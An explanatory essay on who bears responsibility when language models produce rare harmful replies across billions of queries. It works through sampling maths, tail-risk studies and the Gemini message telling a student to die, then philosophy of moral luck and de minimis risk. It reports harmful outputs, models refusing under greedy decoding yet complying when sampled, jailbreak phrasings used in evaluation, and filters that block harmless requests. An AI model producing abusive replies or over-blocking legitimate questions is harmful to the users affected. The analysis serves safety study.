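# Responsibility for rare harmful AI outputs at very large scale

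## How a rare output becomes a near-certain event

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, compose their replies partly at random. A developer, the company that trains a model and sets its defaults, can make a harmful reply to any one query very unlikely but can seldom rule one out. A deployer, often the same company, then offers the model to users, who send it billions of queries. At that volume, a harmful reply with a one-in-a-billion chance per query will probably occur, and someone will read it. People disagree about how much the low odds and the role of chance reduce the developer's responsibility for the consequences.

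Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old college student in Michigan, seems to have been one such reader. He was using Google's Gemini for homework about the difficulties of ageing adults, with his sister beside him. *Google Gemini sends threatening message to student* (2024) dates the exchange to November 13, 2024, and places the threatening reply just after Reddy asked the chatbot to verify a fact. The reply called him "a waste of time and resources" and a burden on society, and asked him to die. CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message* reports Google's explanation that large language models sometimes give "non-sensical responses" and that this was an example. Google also said that the reply had violated its policies and that it had acted to prevent similar outputs. The Reddys thought "non-sensical" far too mild, because the same message could have led a lonely reader who was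 already considering self-harm to act. Reddy also raised the question of liability, noting that a person who threatened someone else might face repercussions.

Google's statement gave no rate for such replies, so it can't be used to work out how unlikely this one was. Some Reddit users suspected that a user had manipulated the chatbot into producing it. Reddy denied provoking it, and Google did not answer CBS News' specific questions about manipulation. The reply could plausibly have been a rare random output from Gemini, which fits Google's account, but this is unproven.

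### How a model draws its words

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, and so on until the reply ends. Picking at random in this way is called sampling. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, treat the whole procedure as a random process and write the probability of a complete reply as a product:

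P(reply) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) × …

Developers and deployers can adjust the draw. The commonest control is temperature, a number T that sharpens or flattens the probabilities. The model first gives each token a raw score s. The software divides every score by T, takes the exponential, and divides by the total so that the results add up to one:

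P(token) = exp(s / T) ÷ (sum of exp(s / T) over all tokens)

Suppose the text so far is "You are not" and only three tokens can follow, with invented scores of 6.8, 4.6 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of these scores are 897.8, 99.5 and 1, which sum to 998.3. At temperature 0.5, the scores double, and the exponentials become roughly 806,130, 9,897 and 1.

| Next token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
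|---|---|---|---|
| alone | 6.8 | 89.9% | 98.8% |
| late | 4.6 | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| needed | 0 | 0.1% | 0.00012% |

Halving the temperature lowers the probability of the unkind continuation from one in a thousand to about one in 800,000, but no temperature above zero lowers it to zero.

Top-p truncation does remove tokens entirely. The software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest group at the top whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold such as 95%, discards the rest and rescales the probabilities of those it kept. In the example at temperature 1, "alone" falls short of 95%, but "alone" and "late" together pass it, so "needed" is dropped. At temperature 0.5, "alone" passes the threshold by itself, so both other tokens are dropped. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token at each step, so the same input should give the same output.

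Truncation removes rare tokens, but a reply can be rare even when each of its tokens was likely. Suppose a reply has thirty tokens, each of which had a 50% chance given the ones before it. No sensible threshold would remove any of them, yet the probability of the whole reply is one half to the thirtieth power, or slightly less than one in a billion. An abusive paragraph can arise in the same way, from a series of steps that were each fairly ordinary given the ones before.

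By that measure, almost every long reply is extremely rare, including the helpful ones, so we learn little from the rarity of one exact wording. We need the combined probability of all the replies to a prompt that would count as harmful. This total is the prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled reply shows the behaviour in question.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much of this probability a single reply can miss. The researchers gave five small open models 313 openly harmful requests, with no trick wording to get round safety training, and used another model to label each reply as harmful or not. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful reply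 to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B the share rose from 0.3%, a single request, to 17.9%. These percentages do not carry over to a commercial chatbot answering homework questions, because the models are small and most users never send such requests. The general finding probably does carry over: a model that looks safe on one try may have a low but nonzero elicitation probability.

All five models also produced some harmful replies under greedy decoding. When the most probable reply to a prompt is harmful, greedy decoding gives that reply to everyone who sends the prompt.

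### From one query to billions

Let p be the per-query probability, which is the elicitation probability averaged over the prompts that users send, and let n be the number of queries. For now, treat the queries as independent of one another. The chance that a given query passes without a harmful output is 1 − p. The chance that all n of them do is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. What is left over is the aggregate risk, the chance that the behaviour occurs at least once in the whole deployment:

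aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The expected count, n × p, is the average number of harmful outputs over a deployment. It is simpler than the aggregate risk and often more useful. When np is far below one, the two figures are nearly equal. For example, when np is 0.001, the aggregate risk is also about 0.1%. They diverge as np grows, because the expected count can exceed one but a probability cannot. For small p, the aggregate risk is very close to 1 − e⁻ⁿᵖ, where e is about 2.718.

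When np = 1, as with a million tries at a one-in-a-million event, the formula gives a 1 − 1/e, or 63%, chance of at least one harmful output, which people can mistake for a guarantee. About 37% of such deployments see no harmful output, another 37% see exactly one, and the remaining 26% see two or more, for an average of one. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues imagine a million queries a day, each with a probability of at least one in a million of a harmful output. They correctly say that such a deployment would average at least one harmful output a day, but they then equate the aggregate risk with np and set both to 1. At exactly one in a million, more than a third of days would pass without a harmful output. Near-certainty takes only somewhat more volume: an expected count of 3 gives a 95% chance of at least one harmful output, and 4.6 gives 99%.

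The same calculation also raises some doubt about the experiment with 10,000 samples. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests even if the model never misbehaved. The 17.9% for Olmo suggests that the judge errs less often than that, at least on Olmo's replies, but false alarms still matter a good deal when real misbehavior is this rare.

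The next table gives the expected count and, after it, the aggregate risk.

| Per-query probability | A million queries | A billion queries | A trillion queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ (one in a million) | 1; 63% | 1,000; virtually 100% | 1,000,000; virtually 100% |
| 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) | 0.001; 0.1% | 1; 63% | 1,000; virtually 100% |
| 10⁻¹² (one in a trillion) | 0.000001; 0.0001% | 0.001; 0.1% | 1; 63% |

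Large chatbots already operate towards the right of this table. ChatGPT users were sending more than 3 billion messages a day in August 2025, according to VentureBeat's *ChatGPT rockets to 700M weekly users ahead of GPT-5 launch*. Slashdot's *ChatGPT Nears 700 Million Weekly Users, Up 4x From Last Year*, quoting CNBC, attributes the figure to OpenAI. If each message gets one reply, ChatGPT answers a million queries in about half a minute at that rate, a billion in eight hours and a trillion in eleven months.

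Traffic has very likely grown since. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, up from roughly 700 million when the message count came out. If the number of messages per user hasn't changed, that would be about 5 billion messages a day. This extrapolation could be too low or too high. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, which would raise the figure, while an influx of new users would lower it.

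Gemini, too, handles a very large number of exchanges besides the one in Michigan. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) also reports that traffic through Google's programming interface, which other companies' software uses to call its models, had reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, or about 46 trillion a day. A single call can use many tokens, but even if every call used 10,000, that would be more than 4 billion calls a day, in addition to what people type into the app.

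At 3 billion messages a day, a one-in-a-billion chance of a harmful output per message means an average of three harmful outputs a day and a 95% chance of at least one on any given day. A one-in-a-trillion chance means about one a year. These probabilities are illustrative, and the actual probability of a given kind of harm depends on the model and on what people ask it.

Testing can miss such rare outputs entirely. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that developers' test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries. A test of 1,000 queries would have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a one-in-a-billion output. Dorman and colleagues give one reason why so many bad outputs are this rare. A freshly trained model often produces undesirable text freely, and later training and filters make that text improbable but not impossible.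 A model can therefore show no failures in testing and still be nearly certain to fail in its first week of release.

The figure np counts harmful outputs, but an output that could hurt someone often does not. Reddy was shaken for more than a day, but his sister was sitting next to him. The expected number of serious injuries is np multiplied by the chance that a harmful output seriously harms its reader. If that chance were one in a thousand, three abusive replies a day would lead to roughly one serious injury a year.

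### Uneven prompts and clustered failures

The derivation used a single p for every query, and real prompts differ enormously. Angell and colleagues found that merely rewording a request, with no hostile intent, can shift the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues accordingly give each query its own elicitation probability and multiply the separate chances of escape:

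aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

When the probability varies between queries, the expected count of harmful outputs is the sum of the individual probabilities, which equals n times their average. For a given list of prompts, the risk of at least one harmful output is at least as high as the simple formula gives with the average p. For example, if two queries have probabilities of 0 and 1, their average is one half and the simple formula gives 75%, but the second query is certain to produce a harmful output. When all the probabilities are tiny, the difference is too small to matter.

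Uneven risk across queries changes where the harm lies and what a developer might do about it. An average risk of one in a billion could mean that every query carries that risk, or that one query in a million carries a risk of one in a thousand and the rest carry none. The expected number of harmful outputs is the same in both cases. In the second case, though, a developer could look for the small set of dangerous prompts and fix the model's responses to them, and the average risk would jump if such prompts became popular.

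Correlation is a bigger problem for the simple formula. If the prompts and the model are fixed, random draws for different users are independent, so multiplying their probabilities is valid. But the prompts and the model are not fixed in advance. Thousands of people may paste in the same popular prompt on the same afternoon, and a faulty update changes everyone's replies at once. Within one conversation, a bad sentence stays in the text that the model reads next and can make further bad sentences more likely.

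Correlation between failures doesn't change the expected number of harmful outputs, because averages add up whether or not events are linked, but it does change how those outputs are spread over time. Suppose a system answers a billion queries a day, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a harmful output. If failures are independent, there is one harmful output a day on average, and a 63% chance of at least one on any given day. If failures come only in bursts of a hundred, the average is still one a day, but a burst happens only about once in a hundred days, so the chance of any harmful output on a given day falls to about 1%. Each burst affects a hundred people, and the chance of at least one burst in a year is about 97%. Assuming independence when failures are correlated therefore overstates how often bad days occur and understates how bad they are, but it still correctly predicts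 that some harm is very likely over a long deployment.

### The dilution argument

The figures so far describe what happens but do not establish who is responsible for it. A developer might reply that they do not change its position, since each harmful output was still a fluke when it occurred. The dilution argument is that randomness and tiny per-query odds reduce the developer's responsibility for a harmful output. It has four premises.

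1. Chance chose the output. The developer built a system that assigns probabilities to replies; it did not select this reply.
2. The risk was negligible. On the query in question, the probability of a harmful output was too small to count.
3. The output was unforeseeable. Nobody could have known that this reply would go to this person at this moment.
4. The developer took reasonable care. It trained the model against such replies, tested it and added filters.

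Therefore, the developer is less responsible for the resulting harm than if it had written the reply itself or its model routinely gave that reply, and it may not be responsible at all.

The following sections test the premises in that order. In its statement about Gemini, Google leaned towards the first premise by calling the reply non-sensical, which presents the message as machine output that nobody meant. Google did not make the full argument, since it conceded that the reply broke its policies and said that it had taken action.

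The conclusion can be either "no responsibility" or "less responsibility". The first is bolder and easier to attack, because one failed premise may be enough to defeat it. The second is harder to refute, because blame and penalties come in degrees, and a defender who loses one premise can still use the others to argue for a reduction. It also matters whether each premise relies on p or np. Negligible risk is a claim about p, while the table above is mostly about np. Which of them should govern is a question for moral philosophy that arithmetic cannot answer.

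It is also hard for a developer to claim both that the risk was negligible and that the harm was unforeseeable. To call the risk negligible, it needs some estimate of p. It also knows roughly how many queries its model answers, so it can multiply the two to estimate how many harmful outputs to expect. Without an estimate of p, it can claim more convincingly that it didn't foresee the harm, but it has little basis for saying that the risk was small.

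## Does chance take the output out of the developer's control?

The first premise of the dilution argument, that the output was chosen by chance, is true in a limited sense. If the abusive reply that Vidhay Reddy got from Gemini was a random draw, nobody at Google picked its words. But the software drew from probabilities that came from the developer's decisions about which text to train on, which replies to reward and penalize in later training, what temperature and truncation to set, and which filters to run on a finished reply. Although the developer doesn't control individual draws, it has imperfect control over the distribution, which determines how many harmful outputs to expect.

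Two imaginary factories show why the distribution matters more. The first makes a hundred million sweets a year, and a faulty machine puts a lethal dose of poison into one sweet per million. The owner knows this and could afford to replace the machine, but keeps using it. Packing scatters the sweets at random, so when someone dies the owner can truthfully say that chance picked the victim. Hardly anyone would accept that as an excuse, because the owner knowingly accepted about a hundred deaths a year.

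In the other factory the poison forms during cooking, through a reaction that no known method can prevent or detect. Its owner can't lower the rate and so has a better excuse for it, but still decides whether to sell the sweets, how many to sell and whether to print a warning on the bag. Sweets are clearly not worth a hundred deaths a year. If the product were a vaccine that caused as many deaths but saved a hundred thousand people a year, selling it with a warning might well be right, because of the lives saved and the lack of a safer vaccine, not because the deaths were random.

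The randomness is the same in both factories, but we judge the owners differently, so something other than randomness must explain the difference. We consider what each owner could have done about the rate, what they would have had to give up to do it, and what good the product does. Language models fall somewhere between the two factories. A developer can nearly always lower the rate of harmful outputs further, but each reduction involves a tradeoff and none brings the rate to zero.

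### Moral luck

The excuse is still somewhat persuasive because it rests on a principle that most people accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls it the Control Principle, which holds that people deserve praise or blame for something only to the extent that it depended on what they could control. It follows that two people who differ only in luck deserve the same assessment.

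Our everyday judgments constantly break this rule. Nagel's *Moral Luck* (1979) describes a truck driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If nothing happens, he has little to reproach himself for. If a child runs into the road and he can't stop in time, he will blame himself for the death, although he was equally negligent in both cases and had no control over the child. Nagel suggests that in cases of negligence we treat culpability as roughly the product of the fault and the seriousness of the outcome. A driver with no fault therefore has nothing to blame himself for, however bad the outcome, though he will feel terrible. Nagel thinks it seems more rational to set luck aside and assess "the actual decision in light of the probabilities", but he doubts that we can ever stop judging by results, and he offers no solution.

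Suppose two developers release equally risky chatbots after equally careful testing. One chatbot sends an abusive reply to a student whose sister is beside him, and the other sends the same reply to someone alone and suicidal, who acts on it. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman, in a proposal described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, separates the scope of responsibility (what someone is responsible for) from its degree (how blameworthy they are). On this view, the second developer is responsible for a death and the first is not, but they are equally blameworthy.

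This counts against the dilution argument. A developer that invokes the Control Principle when a rare output does harm must also give up credit for the rare outputs that happened to hurt nobody. It can then be judged only on its decision to release a model with a given rate of harmful output to a given number of users, which it did control.

Scale also reduces the role of luck. A driver with bad brakes may or may not hit a child, depending on luck. If failures are independent, a developer with an expected count of 1,000 harmful outputs a year will see about 1,000, with a typical deviation of about 32 (the square root of the expected count), and almost never fewer than 900. Two such developers would have nearly the same record. Luck would affect who received the harmful outputs but would have little effect on how many people did. If failures come in bursts, luck has a larger effect on the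 total in any one year.

Observers may still err in the other direction by inferring carelessness from a bad result. In experiments described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, Kneer and Machery gave people stories that differed only in their outcome. People who saw both versions tended to judge the two agents equally blameworthy. Those who saw only one version blamed the agent more when the outcome was worse, almost entirely because they thought the agent had been more negligent. Anyone who hears about a single terrible chatbot reply, without knowing how often such replies occur, is in the same position as the people who saw only one story.

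Bernard Williams, whose paper started the debate along with Nagel's, described a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck and no fault of his own. The driver feels what Williams called agent-regret, which differs from a bystander's sorrow and may include a wish to make amends. We would try to console him, but we would also think worse of him if he treated the death as nothing to do with him. Similarly, a developer that took every precaution would still be more than a bystander to the harm its model did. A company may be unable to feel regret, but it can explain, apologize and compensate.

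### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that learning machines leave nobody to blame. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. A traditional programmer writes every instruction and can find and fix every error, but someone who trains a neural network can't read what it has learned and can only test its behavior from outside. Even those tests go out of date if the network keeps learning in use. In one example, an elevator that adapts to a building's traffic leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this particular delay, so Matthias thought it unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible for it. He allowed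 that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning.

Much of this argument applies to a chatbot, since its developer can't tell from the model's internal numbers how it will behave, just as the elevator's maker couldn't. But the argument is strongest for machines that keep changing after release. Developers generally fix a language model's internal numbers before release and change them only in updates they choose to make, so they can study the same distribution of outputs that users will draw from.

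In a footnote, Matthias addressed the objection that such behavior is at least statistically predictable. He wrote that even if 97% of elevators run close to their best performance, this is no guarantee against errors and so doesn't help to settle responsibility. His argument is right about a single delay but unconvincing about the decision to sell. Nobody choosing whether to put a machine into service has a guarantee about each use, and the error rate is usually the best information available. One of his own examples, a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsies, counts against his argument. The program reports cancer when in doubt because its programmer preferred false alarms to missed tumors. Although the programmer couldn't say which patients would get a wrong diagnosis, he controlled the distribution of errors by deciding which kind would be common and which rare.

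Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue in part that the idea contradicts itself. A gap requires that blame be fitting although nobody can be blamed. But if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and nobody can have a reason to do the impossible. This argument seems insufficient, because Matthias could drop the claim that blame is fitting and still hold that a serious harm has occurred that nobody can justly answer for.

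Their other argument, about indirect blame, is more persuasive. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but he had control earlier, when he could have chosen not to drive. Similarly, the people who designed, built or approved a machine can be to blame for its behavior, even if none of them was near when the harm happened. Sometimes no one is at fault, and then the harm was an accident. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks prefer to talk about control gaps, which exist when a machine exposes people to more risk than is morally acceptable. Its makers have a duty to close such gaps. They also object to judging how much blame is due by imagining that a human had done what the machine did, the comparison Reddy made when he raised the question of liability. They think a young child is often a better comparison, and if a child blurts out something vile, we look at the adults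 in charge.

Kiener goes further in *AI and Responsibility* and finds too many responsible parties where Matthias found none. He starts from Williams's lorry driver, who is not to blame but, in Kiener's view, must answer to the child's parents. The driver must acknowledge his part, explain what precautions he took and show that he takes the loss seriously. Kiener holds that anyone who causes a harm they had a duty to guard against owes such an answer, even if they were not at fault. By this test, Google owed Reddy an answer even if the reply was pure chance. Google began to give one when it admitted that the reply broke its policies, but "non-sensical" was a poor word for the reply.

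Other philosophers reject this kind of responsibility without fault. Kiener cites David Shoemaker, for whom people answer only for what reflects their judgment. On this view, a blameless driver isn't answerable for hitting the child, because he doesn't endorse any reason for doing so and has nothing to change about how he drives. It would be harder to excuse a developer on those grounds, because it released the model knowing that some bad outputs were likely, presumably still stands by that decision, and can change the distribution of outputs for the next billion queries after each incident.

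### Would greedy decoding remove the problem?

A developer could remove the chance in sampling by switching to greedy decoding, so chance is not the real difficulty. Each prompt would then have one fixed reply, and its probability of a harmful reply would be either zero or one. The switch could lower or raise the risk. If 40% of the sampled replies to a prompt are harmful but the greedy reply is a refusal, switching would cut the risk on that prompt to zero. If only 10% of the sampled replies to another prompt are harmful but the greedy reply is one of them, switching would raise the risk to 100%.

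If a model always gave the same reply to the same input, its replies would still vary, because users word their requests differently, paste in different documents and arrive at the same question after different conversations. The per-query probability of harm would become the share of queries whose fixed reply is harmful, and multiplying it by the number of queries would still give the expected number of harmful replies. But anyone who asked again for a better slogan or a different ending to a story would get the same one.

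Greedy decoding also makes the first premise look odd. Chance would no longer select the reply, but the developer would be no better able to predict it, because the developer still wouldn't know what the user would type or how the model would respond. Much of the premise's appeal therefore seems to come from the developer's ignorance, which belongs under the third premise, and little from random sampling.

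That ignorance is partly curable, because a developer can inspect the distribution without waiting for a bad draw. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, define the harmful reachability of a prompt as the total probability of all continuations, up to a set length, that a judge labels harmful:

harmful reachability = sum of P(continuation | prompt) over every continuation judged harmful

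This is the elicitation probability, cut off after a certain number of tokens. Calculating it exactly is infeasible because a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens gives an astronomical number of continuations after only a few steps. Instead, the researchers explore a pruned tree. At each of eight steps, they keep the most likely tokens until these cover 99% of the probability, up to a maximum of two tokens, which leaves at most 256 continuations. A judge labels each one, and the researchers add up the probabilities of the harmful ones. They count everything they pruned as unknown, so if the judge is accurate, the total is a lower bound on the probability of harm.

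Kapoor and colleagues tried this on four small open models with 100 requests for harmful material. Under greedy decoding, all four models gave harmful replies to none of them. (Angell and colleagues, with other requests and another judge, did get some from one of the same models.) The harmful reachability behind those refusals differed by a factor of about a hundred:

| Model | Harmful greedy replies | Harmful reachability |
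|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.211 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0.002 |

A tester who looked at one greedy reply per request would rate the models equally safe, but with sampling, Mistral would begin a harmful reply about one time in five. To check the reachability measure, the researchers wrapped 30 of the requests in 18 standard phrasings used to get round refusals, drew 100 replies to each combination and had a different judge label them. Prompts with higher reachability tended to produce more harmful replies, with a rank correlation (1 is a perfect match) ranging from 0.53 for Llama to 0.73 for the larger Qwen model.

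Eight tokens are only a few words, so the judge can assess little more than whether the model has started to comply. The pruning is also too coarse for very rare events. Keeping 99% of the probability at each of eight steps would leave about 8% unexplored, and the limit of two tokens can discard much more. A method like this can reveal a one-in-five chance, or even one in 500, but it can't show that a chance is below one in a billion. Still, a developer that looked only at refusals would have little excuse for being surprised by harms as likely as Mistral's.

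### Developer, deployer and persistent user

With sampling, users can resend a prompt and get a different reply, which greedy decoding doesn't allow. Someone who keeps sending the same prompt will need 1/p attempts on average to get a harmful reply, where p is the prompt's elicitation probability. If p is 0.211, that is about five attempts, and ten attempts would give a 91% chance of at least one harmful reply. If p is 0.002, it is 500 attempts, which is tedious by hand but easy for a program. If p is one in a billion, a user who got a new reply every ten seconds would need more than 300 years on average.

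A user who keeps asking until the model produces something vile, and then uses it to hurt somebody, has chosen that output in a way that neither chance nor the developer did. That user deserves most of the blame. If Reddy had provoked Gemini's message, as some Reddit users suspected, we would think differently about Google's part in it. But the user's motive matters as well as the number of attempts. A student who asks for a third version of an essay is also resampling, but hasn't chosen any harmful output that turns up.

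A user's persistence doesn't by itself relieve the developer of responsibility. Kiener, following Zimmerman, rejects the picture of responsibility as a pie, in which a larger slice for one person leaves less for the rest. In one of his examples, an engineer's software mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road and speeds the car up, while the car's owner has fitted tires that grip badly in the wet. The car crashes only because of both, and both people have to answer for the crash. They may differ in how much they are to blame and in how urgently they must explain themselves, but what one did doesn't excuse the other.

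The division of responsibility therefore depends on what each party could have changed. The developer sets the elicitation probabilities and knows, or could find out, that some prompts yield harmful replies within five attempts. The deployer chooses the audience and often the temperature, can add filters, and can limit how many times a user regenerates a reply. If a tutoring company offered a general-purpose model to children, raised the temperature to make it livelier and switched off an optional filter, the distribution of outputs would differ from the one the developer tested. The company would bear much of the responsibility for that distribution, although the developer would still have to answer for what it had told the company about the risks. When one company is both developer and deployer, as Google is with Gemini's own app, it has the controls and duties of both.

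### What a lower rate costs

Each way of lowering the rate of harmful replies has a drawback. A lower temperature makes replies more alike, and if a harmful reply was already the most likely one, it becomes even more likely. Training a model to refuse more tends to make it refuse some harmless requests too. The drawback of filters that check finished replies is easier to calculate, and it comes mostly from how rare harmful replies are.

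Suppose that one reply in a million is harmful, and that a filter catches 99% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Among a million replies it will catch the one harmful reply, almost certainly, and block about 1,000 harmless ones. In general:

harmless replies blocked per harmful reply caught ≈ false-alarm rate ÷ (catch rate × per-query probability)

In this example, the filter blocks 0.001 ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001), or about 1,010, harmless replies for each harmful one it catches. At 3 billion messages a day, it would stop 2,970 harmful replies, let 30 through and block 3 million harmless ones. This ratio gets worse as the model gets safer. If better training cut the harmful rate to one in a billion, the same filter would block about a million harmless replies for each harmful one it caught.

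Someone who sends ten messages a day would lose a harmless reply only about once in a hundred days. A developer that objects to the 3 million blocked replies is adding up tiny losses across all its users, so it must add up the tiny risks of harm in the same way. Whether preventing one harmful output justifies a thousand minor annoyances depends on how bad the output is. Losing a thousand harmless replies seems worth it to prevent a suicide, but not to prevent a rude joke. The lost replies will probably fall mostly on people who ask about medicine, abuse or self-harm for good reasons, some of whom badly need an answer.

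Developers can reduce the number of harmless replies that the filter blocks. If the dangerous prompts are concentrated in one query in a thousand, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harmful reply, and the developer can recognize those prompts, it can filter only the replies to them. The average rate of harmful replies is still one in a million, but the filter now blocks only about one harmless reply for each harmful one. Because replies are random, the software can also discard a flagged reply and draw another, so a false alarm often causes only a short delay. This works only if the filter checks the reply before the user sees it, which is difficult for chatbots that display their words as they generate them. Where it does work, the developer has some control over even a single draw, because software that it chose inspects each reply before release.

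A second filter looks like a cheap way to go further. If each filter misses 1% of harmful replies and the software blocks whatever either one flags, the pair should miss only one in 10,000, at the price of nearly twice as many false alarms. That multiplication assumes that the second filter does as well on the replies that fooled the first as it does on others. The correct formula is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

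Filters trained on similar examples will probably miss the same kinds of harmful replies, such as those in an unusual language or threats phrased politely. If two filters each miss one harmful reply in 100 and their errors are independent, the pair misses one in 10,000. But if the second filter misses half of what the first missed, the pair misses one in 200, which is fifty times as many.

Training and filtering can fail on the same outputs. Suppose a model would have produced 10,000 harmful replies, and a developer trains it with a judge that detects 9,900 of them and always misses the other 100. Training eliminates 99% of the replies the judge can detect, which leaves 99 of those and all 100 of the others. The developer then uses the same judge as a filter. A filter that missed 1% of the remaining 199 at random would let through about two, but this one catches the 99 and lets through the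 other 100. A developer therefore has to test a second layer on the outputs that got past the first to know how much it adds.

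## When is a small probability small enough to ignore?

A developer that has trained and filtered its model but still can't eliminate harmful replies may argue that the remaining risk is too small to count. This is the second premise of the dilution argument, and it resembles how people reason about small dangers. Few people think about dying in a crash before they drive to the shops, and the philosopher Martin Smith writes that he would treat the risk of a fatal car accident as *de minimis*. Risk managers use that term for risks low enough to leave out of a decision. It comes from a legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles.

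Ignoring a risk is different from accepting it. A patient who takes a drug despite a common side effect has weighed that effect against the benefit, whereas someone who treats a risk as de minimis leaves it out of the decision. Similarly, a developer that claims its chatbot does more good than harm has to account for both, but one that calls the harm negligible is claiming that the harm doesn't need to be examined.

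### Setting a threshold

The simplest version of the de minimis principle lets us ignore any risk whose probability is below a threshold, such as one in a million. Another version applies the threshold to probability times severity, so a worse harm has to be less likely before we may ignore it. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, reject both. They start with earlier proposals for where to set the threshold, most of which the philosopher Martin Peterson had already criticized.

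One proposal was to ignore man-made risks that are no greater than the natural risk of the same kind. But some natural risks, such as radon, are far from negligible, and many man-made risks have no natural counterpart. Another proposal was to ignore risks if nobody could ever establish whether they had done any harm. Suppose a chemical raises everyone's chance of dying from a disease by half a percentage point. The victims are easy to identify if the disease is otherwise almost unknown, but if it already kills 10% of people, the same number of extra deaths can't be distinguished from ordinary variation. A fixed threshold is arbitrary, because nobody can explain why a risk of one in a million is negligible and a risk 0.001% higher is not. Peterson preferred a vague threshold, with one in a trillion clearly below it.

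Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that even a vague threshold must depend on how many people are exposed. A one-in-10,000 lifetime risk of death would probably kill nobody in a village of 100 people, but Peterson's one-in-a-trillion risk would kill a hundred million in an imaginary population of 10²⁰.

If the threshold for ignoring a risk depends on how many people are exposed to it, then it also matters how we group those people. Suppose that a one-in-a-million risk of death is negligible if it falls on no more than a thousand people, and that a policy would impose it on ten million. A national regulator would have to take the risk seriously, because about ten people would die. But if ten thousand towns of a thousand people each decided separately, every town could correctly treat the risk as negligible, even though about ten people would still die across all the towns.

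Defenders who apply the principle locally will therefore sometimes disregard a practically certain death, although the principle was meant to set aside risks that almost surely make no difference. Those who apply it globally have to add up the risk over everyone affected, now and in the future, together with other risks that people will introduce later. Nobody can do that calculation, and requiring it would defeat the principle's purpose as a shortcut.

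The global half of the dilemma is less of a problem for a critic of developers than for a regulator of chemicals. A regulator who wants to show that a risk is negligible needs the total harm from every source, but a critic who wants to show that it isn't needs only a partial total, because further harms can only add to it. A developer that expects thousands of harmful outputs from its own model this year can tell that the risk is not negligible without counting other companies' models or next year's.

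Lundgren and Stefánsson have a separate objection to ignoring small risks completely. Suppose a committee is choosing between two playground paints that are identical except that one might cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If the risk is below the threshold, ignoring it makes the two paints equally good, but the committee should obviously choose the safe one. Similarly, a developer should adopt a free fix for a harm with a one-in-a-trillion chance per query.

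The de minimis principle still has defenders. The risk researchers Aven and Seif called it useful in practice, and Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) responded to them in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, keeps a threshold but bases it on how abnormal an event would be rather than how improbable. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) reject this version too, in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* Even if Smith's version succeeds, it probably wouldn't help a developer. If an abnormal event is one that calls for special explanation, a rare random draw isn't abnormal. Software that samples from a distribution containing abusive replies will occasionally produce one, and this needs no more explanation than somebody winning the lottery.

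### Three ways to count the same risk

Suppose a model has a one in a hundred million chance of producing a harmful output on each query, and each of its billion users sends ten queries a day.

| Unit | Queries | Risk of harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| One query | 1 | 1 in 100 million |
| One user for a year | 3,650 | about 1 in 27,000 |
| All users for a year | 3.65 trillion | about 36,500 harmful outputs expected |

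All three rows correctly describe the same model, but a developer defending the second premise would quote the first. If one harmful output in a thousand seriously injures its reader, each user's yearly risk of injury is about 1 in 27 million, and we should expect 36 or 37 injuries a year.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, lists ignoring tiny chances as one of five mistakes in "moral mathematics". In one of his examples, a voter in a large marginal state has an estimated one-in-a-hundred-million chance of deciding a US presidential election, the same odds as the single query. If the better candidate's victory would benefit two hundred million Americans, the expected benefit of one vote is twice the average benefit to each of them, which could easily be worth a trip to the polling station.

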